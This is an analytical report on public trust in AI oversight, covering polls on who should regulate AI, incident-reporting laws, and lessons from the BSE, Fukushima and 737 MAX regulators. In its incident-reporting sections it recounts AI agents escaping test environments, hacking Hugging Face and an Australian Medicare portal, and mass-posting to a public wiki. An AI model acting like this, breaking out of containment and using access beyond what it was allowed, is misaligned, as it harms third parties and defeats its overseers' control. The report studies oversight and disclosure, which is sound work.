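However, Navigator's format may make the experts look more popular than they are. Letting people pick three options measures how many find each one acceptable, which can differ from how many like it best. Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 most trust a federal agency, 30 an international organisation and 30 the companies, and that all of them put independent experts second. Everyone would then include the experts in their three, giving the experts a score of 100% even though they were nobody's first choice.

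Verasight is correct that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge safety, but 56% of people chose neither. More people wanted the government to have the final say (49%) than trusted it over Anthropic to judge a model's safety (30%). The questions offered different alternatives to the government, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the distinction between legitimacy and trust. Some people may accept that an elected government has the right to decide even if they doubt that it will decide well. This would also explain why 53% of Democrats wanted the government to have the final say, although 74% had told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in it on AI.

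Distrust of AI companies is the most consistent result. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. YouGov's November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), was also about leaders. Asking about leaders may make the companies look worse, since a person can dislike a chief executive and still think the firm's engineers test their models carefully.

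In an October survey by the University of Southern California's centre for climate journalism, 71% of Americans did not trust big tech companies at all to act in society's best interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) presents these figures alongside others on AI regulation, but the trust questions were about building data centres, and the survey was for a podcast on that subject. Someone who fears higher electricity bills might distrust both tech companies and the government on data centres without having any view on who should test an AI model.

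Support for independent checks is very high, but "independent" means different things in different polls. The experts in Navigator's poll are outside both the government and the industry. Verasight found 89% support for requiring reviews of the most powerful models by "independent third parties", which could include auditors that the companies choose and pay. Quinnipiac found 86% support for making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and a government agency could write those standards. A legislator could therefore cite each poll in support of a different institution.

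Independent experts also cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a model unless a law gives them that power. The public does not seem to want them to replace the government. In Verasight's poll, 81% of respondents (83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans) thought the government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Most people would probably be satisfied if outside experts tested models and the government acted on the results. Judgement and enforcement, two of the six tasks of oversight, would then depend on the reputations of different institutions.

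British polling shows why people might want AI oversight to be independent of the government as well as of technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that argues for binding AI rules, polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) reports that 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. About half (51%) did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 89% thought it important that AI is regulated independently. The question about the government suggested a reason for distrust that people might not have thought of themselves, so the 84% probably overstates how many were already worried about it.

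The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports an earlier survey of 3,513 UK residents, in which 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. This result concerns users' trust in AI products. It suggests that a good regulator could make people more willing to use AI, but it does not show that they trust any existing regulator.

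The general pattern predates the 2026 polls. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* and Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, both reviews of earlier research, found broad support for regulation but limited trust in companies and governments to carry it out. Political bias is unlikely to explain the result, because pollsters with different sponsors agree. Navigator, for example, found that 66% of Americans wanted more AI regulation, a smaller share than the 76% in the university survey who thought the government was doing too little.

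### Opinions about institutions that do not exist yet

Many survey respondents have little knowledge to base their answers on. About half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, and in 2025 fewer than half had heard "a lot" about AI. When a survey of all 50 states that year asked whether federal AI regulation would go too far or not far enough, about a third were not sure. According to Stanford HAI, 38% of those with a high school education or less were unsure, compared with 28% of college graduates. But in Pew's March 2025 survey, 91% of Americans gave an opinion on whether they trusted the country on AI. Some of them probably formed that opinion as they answered.

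Opinions like these can change quickly as people hear more. In December 2025, 7% of Americans in Navigator's polling put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026 the share had risen to 21%, although 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. As AI becomes a bigger political issue, voters may also increasingly adopt their party's views of its regulators.

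The wording of a survey question affects answers more when people know little about the subject. A survey by Ipsos and Google, which has an interest in the subject, found that 58% of people worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% preferred to protect industries through regulation. The wording may have favoured innovation, because it paired innovation with medical progress and regulation with protecting industries rather than people. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 89% agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down.

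Survey findings can also be overstated when others report them. According to Parker, one of the British findings was that 89% of people said independent regulation is important. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported this as 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Someone could think independent regulation is important and still prefer to give the job to an existing body.

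The institutions that do best in these polls benefit from being hypothetical. Navigator's independent experts have no record of missing a dangerous model or blocking a popular one, and nobody knows who they are or who pays them. Navigator compares its proposed federal agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, so some people were probably rating the FDA instead. A real panel of experts would have named members, whose past employers and political donations would soon be public. Navigator's 48% is a better guide to what people want from an overseer than to how many would trust a real one. A more useful poll would question the same people before and after a real body made an unpopular decision, such as withdrawing a model that millions of people used.

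## What companies and their staff tell regulators

Any institution a country chooses to oversee AI will depend on the companies for most of what it knows. Developers run the tests, keep the records and may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so they are usually the first to learn of a dangerous ability or an accident.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had seen models escaping in late May and let the test continue. So for several weeks, probably nobody outside OpenAI could have warned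 Hugging Face.

Outsiders sometimes find an incident first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers discovered about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had written to the site, and the company then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers could reconstruct what happened because the wiki was public. Outsiders would have no such record if a model showed during a private test that it could help design a weapon.

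### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The Australian government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the timeline:

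| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, hacks the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
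| 15 September | The agency confirms that the security flaw exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and a deadline could have prevented that delay. The last nine days of delay occurred within the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

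OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or patients' records. At first, Australia had to rely on the company for both this assurance and the news of the breach.

### Who must trust whom

Information can reach a regulator in several ways, and each depends on a different kind of trust:

| Channel | Who decides to speak | What they must trust others to do |
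|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident report | The company | The regulator must protect trade secrets and treat an honest report more leniently than a concealed incident |
| Voluntary access for government testers | The company | The testers must keep the model secure, judge it competently and use what they learn only for the agreed purpose |
| Protected whistleblowing | An employee | The regulator must hide the employee's identity, understand the evidence and act on it |
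| Public resignation | An employee who leaves | The public and politicians must listen |

Even a mandatory report involves some choice, because the company first decides whether an incident qualifies. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" but is not entirely clear about how serious they must be. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), it filed no formal report on the wiki or on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident and alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. The company may therefore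 have believed that it had nothing to report.

A company also has reasons to interpret the duty narrowly. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost it €10 million in legal fees and lost business, and being caught hiding it would cost €100 million. If money were all that mattered, the company would report only if it put the chance of exposure above 10%. A regulator can lower the cost of reporting, and the Commission has tried to do so by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Independent researchers and whistleblowers make exposure more likely, so they can increase reporting even of incidents they never discover.

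Companies can also disclose more than the law requires. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting "misalignment", roughly AI behaviour that its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally. These reports are useful, but OpenAI wrote the rules for what to include and can change them.

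Voluntary access for testers has a similar weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release, with the developers' agreement. Its staff can look for dangers that the company missed and that would therefore not appear in any incident report. But a company that dislikes the findings can refuse access to its next model, so testers without legal powers may hesitate to publish harsh conclusions.

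Employees may know about problems that their employer would rather not report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a hidden test result would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

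Such an engineer's evidence may also be ambiguous. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI asks staff to escalate safety concerns that discussion has not resolved, but also to consider whether a decision was well-intentioned and well-reasoned. It tells them that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is reasonable advice for most workplace disputes, but in AI safety, a disagreement about how to interpret a worrying test may be the only warning, and a cautious employee might not report it.

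Some employees have gone directly to the public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic over three years, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though not that it was fake, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such powerful AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed that the danger was real. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence.

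David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

From these resignations, the public learned how two well-placed people judged their employers, which no official form would have recorded. Regulators got much less information they could use. An inspector who hears that a company's culture is broken still does not know which test to examine, while a confidential complaint with a date and a file name might be enough to start an inquiry. Someone who has resigned can also describe past problems but will not see the next one. It is unclear whether either of them would have stayed if they had trusted a regulator to act. Coxon objected to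 private companies making these decisions at all, which a whistleblower hotline could not resolve.

### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

Few governments require reports on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with such mandates, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws:

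| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models, defined by the computing power used in training | Large developers of frontier models |
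| What | Serious incidents and the measures taken to correct them | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | Safety incidents, defined much as in California |
| How fast | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

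The EU's deadlines come from the *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company can send an incomplete report first, but must update it at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a standard form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

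If the Medicare breach had been reportable in all three places, and assuming OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August, the deadlines for reporting it would have been 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August under California's law. California's law probably would not have applied, though, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. None of the three requires a company to tell a foreign government when the company's AI hacks that government. A report to EU or Californian officials would have helped Australia only if those officials had passed it on.

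The scope of the EU's reporting duty is also uncertain. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack but may not cover similar incidents in the future. One difficulty is the Act's exemption for research, which may apply while companies use new models internally, before putting them on the market.

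California deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to a California Assembly analysis, a catastrophic risk here means one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The summaries could give officials an early warning, but the developer still decides what the assessment examines.

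### Persuasion first, sanctions in reserve

Regulators have long argued about whether to cooperate with companies or punish them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed doing both in a fixed order. A regulator should normally start with persuasion. If persuasion fails, the regulator issues a warning, then imposes fines and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator becomes lenient again.

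Ayres and Braithwaite picture these steps as a pyramid, because most cases should end at the bottom. The severe penalties at the top make this possible. A company that knows the regulator can eventually shut it down has a reason to settle early, and the regulator can be friendly because it can turn to harsher penalties if that fails. Starting with punishment would lose the goodwill of companies that were willing to comply and teach them to share as little information as possible.

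Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI then voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments that they can't break out of.

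The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations, which would be the next step. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

By disclosing the hacks, the companies therefore helped bring about the investigations they now face. Other developers might conclude that staying silent is safer. But a regulator that ignored two serious hacks because the companies had admitted them could not credibly threaten its harshest penalties. The Commission can still encourage disclosure by making any penalty for a disclosed incident clearly smaller than the penalty for hiding one.

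The best-known evidence for responsive regulation comes from Australian nursing homes. *Trust and Compliance* (1994), by Braithwaite and the sociologist Toni Makkai, used data from a project that covered 410 homes. Government teams had rated each home on 31 standards, such as whether residents received proper medical care and could make their own choices. The researchers interviewed the homes' directors after an inspection and compared that inspection's ratings with those from the next one, up to two years later. Compliance tended to improve in homes where the directors felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

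In a companion study, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), Makkai and Braithwaite found that compliance improved after visits by inspectors who made their disapproval of failures clear but remained respectful. It fell after visits by inspectors who treated the managers as bad people. Inspectors who simply tolerated failures did worse than those who combined disapproval with respect.

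The follow-up inspections make this stronger evidence than a single survey, because the ratings changed after the treatment the directors described. But inspectors' trust was not randomly assigned. Inspectors may have trusted the managers who seemed most likely to improve, in which case trust would have predicted better compliance without causing it.

AI companies may also be harder to check than nursing homes. The inspectors could walk through a home and talk to its residents, so they had a good chance of catching a manager who abused their trust. A regulator that trusts an AI developer may be unable to tell whether the developer has left out a test result. The nursing-home findings are therefore a good reason to treat a developer with respect, but they don't support accepting its reports without checking them.

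Friendly relations also make regulatory capture easier. To prevent it, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups all the information the regulator has, a place in its negotiations with a company, and the same right to take the company to court. Such a group could have compared OpenAI's account of the RubyGems incident with the researchers' and asked the AI Office why it accepted one over the other. The group might also grow too close to the industry, so Ayres and Braithwaite want other groups to be able to compete for its place.

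### Why pilots report to NASA

American aviation found a different way to make people willing to speak. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached Trans World.

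America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began collecting reports of such close calls in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone. The FAA still pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

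Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Analysts read each account and may phone the sender for details. They then remove names and other identifying information, return the identifying part of the form to the sender, and add many of the anonymous accounts to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others without revealing who sent it.

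The FAA may not use a report to punish its sender. If the FAA learns of a reported violation another way, it can still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence, provided that the violation was unintentional, the sender reported it within 10 days and the FAA had not found them in violation in the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. The system has collected more than two million reports and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

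The aviation case is strong evidence that people's willingness to report depends on who receives the reports, since the same people had hesitated to report to the FAA. But the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is, because some pilots report mainly to protect themselves and others never report.

In an AI version, immunity from the regulator would be of little use to engineers. A pilot fears losing a government licence, but an AI engineer needs no licence and is more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing trade secrets. A neutral body could help only if the law also protected staff from their employer and overrode the confidentiality agreements they had signed.

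### Secrecy and the public's ability to check

Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test could help attackers or show competitors how the developer trains its models. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. In California, developers and the public can file reports confidentially through the state's portal, according to Cal OES. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the reports on internal use.

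But if everything stays secret, the public cannot tell whether the regulator read a report, understood it or acted on it. The Medicare documents, for example, became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. They revealed the unnoticed email and the nine days it took the news to reach the prime minister's office. Without them, Australians would have heard mainly about OpenAI's delays. Whatever its effect on public trust, the disclosure gave people a better basis for judging their government.

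California's compromise is an annual summary of critical safety incidents that omits the companies' names. The state must begin publishing these summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Removing names works in aviation because a report could have come from any of thousands of crews. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet California's definition of a large frontier developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Even with five or ten such companies, readers could often guess which one a detailed summary described, and other developers would learn little from a summary vague enough to prevent this.

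A better compromise would be to let a few outsiders see the full reports. A parliamentary committee or a vetted public-interest group, required to keep technical details secret, could check how the regulator responded and publish its conclusions. The public would have to trust those outsiders without seeing the evidence, but that trust is easier to justify when they do not answer to the regulator or the company.

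Confidentiality also matters less once the danger has passed. Under the EU code, a company submits its final report after it has dealt with the incident, so the AI Office could then publish an edited version without helping attackers much, though the code does not require this.

Aviation keeps close calls confidential but investigates accidents in public. The same approach would suit AI. An incident that harmed an outside organisation, such as the Medicare breach, would lead to a public report naming the company. As far as is known, the escapes that OpenAI saw in late May had not yet hurt anyone, so an engineer could have reported them in confidence to a neutral body. That body might have warned other companies before the models reached Hugging Face.

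## How regulators lose and regain public trust

Few people will ever read an incident report, so most will judge an AI regulator by how it seems to make decisions. The OECD's latest Trust Survey compared how strongly 27 opinions about government were linked to trusting it. The strongest link was with the belief that the government bases its decisions on the best available evidence.

### What goes with trust in government

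The table gives some of the OECD's results. Each figure compares people who hold the opinion more strongly with otherwise similar people.

| Opinion | Institution trusted | Higher likelihood of trust (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Government decisions draw on the best available evidence | National government | 6.0 |
| The government balances the interests of current and future generations | National government | 4.2 |
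| The government would support people in an economic crisis | National government | 3.1 |
| Administrative services are satisfactory | National civil service | 5.4 |
| People can voice their views on decisions affecting their community | Local government | 6 |

"More strongly" means by one standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, this is the gap between an average person and someone whose opinion is more favourable than that of about 84% of the population. The analysis excludes people who gave the neutral answer on trust. Of the rest, about 48% trust their national government (40 / (40 + 43)), so a six-point difference is roughly the gap between 48% and 54%.

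The 6.0 is an average. The OECD used a logistic regression, in which the same change in opinion has the largest effect on people who are about equally likely to trust the government or not. If p is a person's probability of trusting the government and β is the strength of the link, a small change in opinion shifts that probability by about p(1 − p)β. With β = 0.24, the shift is 0.25 × 0.24, or 6 percentage points, for someone at p = 0.5, but only about 2 points for someone at p = 0.9.

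None of these figures shows that better use of evidence would raise trust. OECD's *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis* warns that the opinions are all correlated with each other and that the relationship with trust probably runs both ways. Most respondents have never seen how a ministry uses research, so a person who already trusts the government will tend to assume that it consults the evidence. The model also drops 20% to 40% of observations because it excludes neutral answers and anyone who skipped a question.

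Changes over time are somewhat more informative. In most of the countries where trust in the national government rose or fell by at least four points between 2023 and 2025, changing opinions of how public institutions behave accounted for at least 40% of the change. Opinions of how the government handles complex, long-term problems mattered much more than opinions of everyday services, according to the OECD. But people reported their opinions and their trust in the same interview, so a popular new prime minister could have improved both.

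An AI regulator would not issue passports or pay benefits, so it could not earn trust by providing good service, as much of the civil service can. The public would have to judge it by news about its decisions, and much of that news would be about failures.

### Whether trust is lost faster than it is gained

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that regulators are at a permanent disadvantage because trust is easier to destroy than to create, an idea that became known as the asymmetry principle. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he reported a study in which 103 students rated how 45 imaginary news items about a nearby nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news.

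Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to regain. An accident is a definite event, while safety is a long period without one. People also find bad news more believable than good news. Distrust then persists because people who distrust an organisation avoid it or assume the worst about whatever it does.

Later research suggests that part of the asymmetry comes from what people already believe. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. People who distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both bad and good news. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry found bad news more informative than good news. If most of Slovic's students were already wary of nuclear power, their answers would look like a general rule about trust even if people who liked nuclear power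 reacted differently.

In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tested whether bad news affects trust more than good news does, using news about genetically modified food and 396 people in Britain. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people with firm views on either side mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news still weighed more with people in the middle. Many people have no firm view of AI regulators yet, and they may be the most easily put off by an early failure.

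All three studies examined how people would react to news, usually imaginary news. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of this field, Siegrist (2021) notes that most of the research relies on surveys, which reveal little about causes.

Trends in public trust only partly fit the asymmetry principle. Greece fits it well, since more than half of Greeks tended to trust their government in 2004 but only 7% did in 2012, at the low point of the economic crisis. The economy has since recovered much of its strength, yet trust never rose above 37% in the following decade. Iceland and South Korea don't fit, because trust in their national governments rose quickly after large falls between 2021 and 2023. From 2023 to 2025, it rose from 36% to 59% in Iceland and from 37% to 51% in South Korea, and both countries changed governments during those two years.

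*A crisis of political trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) combined surveys from 1958 to 2019 and found that trust in parliaments, governments and parties has generally declined, while trust in bodies that carry out policy, such as the police and civil service, has been stable or rising. Regulators belong to the second group. If trust were always easier to lose than to gain, it should have declined in both groups.

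Voters can replace a government, but a regulator usually keeps its staff and name after a failure unless the legislature abolishes it. Britain and Japan more or less abolished their regulators after those regulators failed, while the United States kept its own.

### Mad cow disease and Britain's Food Standards Agency

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. It spread through cattle feed that contained the remains of other cattle. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both protecting consumers and supporting farmers, and for years ministers told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of cameras.

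In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in ten young people. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. In 2000 a public inquiry led by Lord Phillips reported that the government had not lied, because officials had believed that the risk to humans was remote. They had been preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. The inquiry concluded that the campaign to reassure the public was a mistake, and that people felt betrayed after the 1996 announcement.

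The ministry had taken useful precautions, including a ban on the suspect feed in 1988 and a ban on eating the riskiest parts of cattle in 1989. But by insisting that beef was safe, ministers made it harder to explain why the precautions mattered, and slaughterhouses did not always follow them carefully.

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, several months before the inquiry reported. It took over food safety from the agriculture ministry, which the government soon abolished. The agency has no duty to promote farming, and its board meets in public. Ministers still make most of the rules, but the law allows the agency to publish its advice to them, so the public can see when they ignore it.

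The agency's own surveys recorded growing confidence in it during its first few years. In its more recent *Food and You 2* surveys, roughly 70% to 80% of people who knew something about the agency said they trusted it to do its job. These surveys began only after the crisis, so they can't show how much trust the scandal destroyed. Human cases peaked around 2000 and then almost stopped, which would probably have helped any regulator regain trust.

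### Fukushima and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority

An earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Two major inquiries called the accident man-made. According to the summary in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013), the inquiries found that the direct causes were foreseeable and that the operator, the government and the regulators had failed to meet the most basic safety requirements. The main regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

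Trust in Japan's nuclear regulation was already low before the Fukushima accident, after a series of earlier accidents that included one that killed two workers at Tokai-mura in 1999. In early 2007, 19% of Japanese people agreed that the existing rules were sufficient to control nuclear power. By July 2011, only 9% did. The Associated Press reported that in a Fuji Television poll soon after the Fukushima accident, 81% of voters distrusted the government's information about it. This distrust was mostly warranted, since the inquiries largely agreed with the doubters.

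Poortinga and Aoyagi found no such collapse in Britain. The share of Britons who wanted more nuclear power stations rose from 17% in 2010 to 23% in 2011, possibly because people blamed the earthquake and tsunami, which seemed unlikely in Britain, and never heard that the inquiries had blamed the regulators. A failure by one country's AI regulator might similarly do little damage to trust in another's, even if both made the same mistake.

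In September 2012, Japan replaced the old regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the economy ministry. The authority broadcasts its meetings online and wrote stricter safety standards that every reactor had to meet before restarting. In November 2024 it issued its first formal rejection under those standards, refusing permission for a reactor at Tsuruga to restart because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

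Public acceptance of nuclear power in Japan has recovered considerably. Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012) found that 70% of Japanese people wanted to reduce the country's reliance on it. In October 2024, a survey by JAERO, a foundation that promotes understanding of nuclear power, found that 58% accepted its use for the time being (*Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, 2025). The questions differ, and people can accept nuclear power because electricity is expensive without trusting the nuclear regulator. In a survey from about 2019 reported by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, only 18% said they would approve of restarts once a plant had met the new standards, and 50% thought the public had not been persuaded.

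The evaluation by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority of its public communications (2026) surveyed 7,100 people aged 20 to 69 online. About 38% considered the authority a trustworthy source of nuclear information, and the most common answer was the middle one. Trust was about 50% among people who had heard of the authority and 22% among those who had not. The 38% is a great improvement on the distrust found in a 2011 poll, although that poll asked about the government as a whole.

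The share of people who have heard of the authority has fallen from 70–80% just after its creation to about 50%. The evaluation recommends making the authority better known to raise trust. That might work, but people who already trust public bodies may simply pay more attention to them. Interviews with 30 people for the same evaluation point to a more specific problem. Most had heard about reactors restarting but did not know how the authority had decided they were safe. The authority had published a large amount of evidence for its decisions, but on a website that many of them found dense and hard to use.

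The 22-point rise in trust in Japan's national government is also inconclusive, because some of it may come from a change in the question's wording. The OECD replaced the Japanese term for "central government" with a phrase closer to "national administrative bodies".

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the Federal Aviation Administration

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand how powerful the software had become.

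After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. After the second crash, China was the first to ground the aircraft, and most other countries did so before the FAA. A congressional committee later blamed the crashes on Boeing's mistakes and secrecy and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

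The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, published the proposed changes for comment and took back the final inspection of each new MAX from Boeing. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who do work on its behalf and barred Boeing from pressuring them. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and later limited Boeing's production.

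No regular poll seems to have tracked trust in the FAA through these events. The nearest substitute is polling on whether people think flying is safe. AP-NORC found that 71% of Americans thought so in early 2024, soon after the panel blew off, and 64% a year later, after a collision over Washington killed 67 people. Most passengers evidently kept flying, but that may reflect their trust in pilots, or their need to travel, more than their trust in the regulator.

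Foreign regulators changed their behaviour more clearly. They had usually accepted the FAA's approval of American aircraft with little checking of their own. After the crashes, the European Union's aviation agency reviewed the MAX itself and cleared it two months after the FAA. Countries that rely on American or British tests of AI models could react the same way if the testers made a serious mistake. An overseer might therefore lose the trust of its foreign counterparts long before most voters had heard of the overseer.

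### Which reforms preceded recovery

The three cases share several reforms, but trust afterwards differed:

| | Food Standards Agency | Nuclear Regulation Authority | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from industry promotion | Yes, from 2000 | Yes, from 2012 | Yes, since 1996 |
| Published evidence | Public board meetings and published advice | Meetings broadcast online | Proposed changes to the MAX published for comment |
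| Power to say no | Limited; ministers make most rules | Strong; can keep reactors shut | Strong, but slow to use it in 2019 |
| Trust afterwards | High among those who know the agency | Partial recovery | No direct measure |

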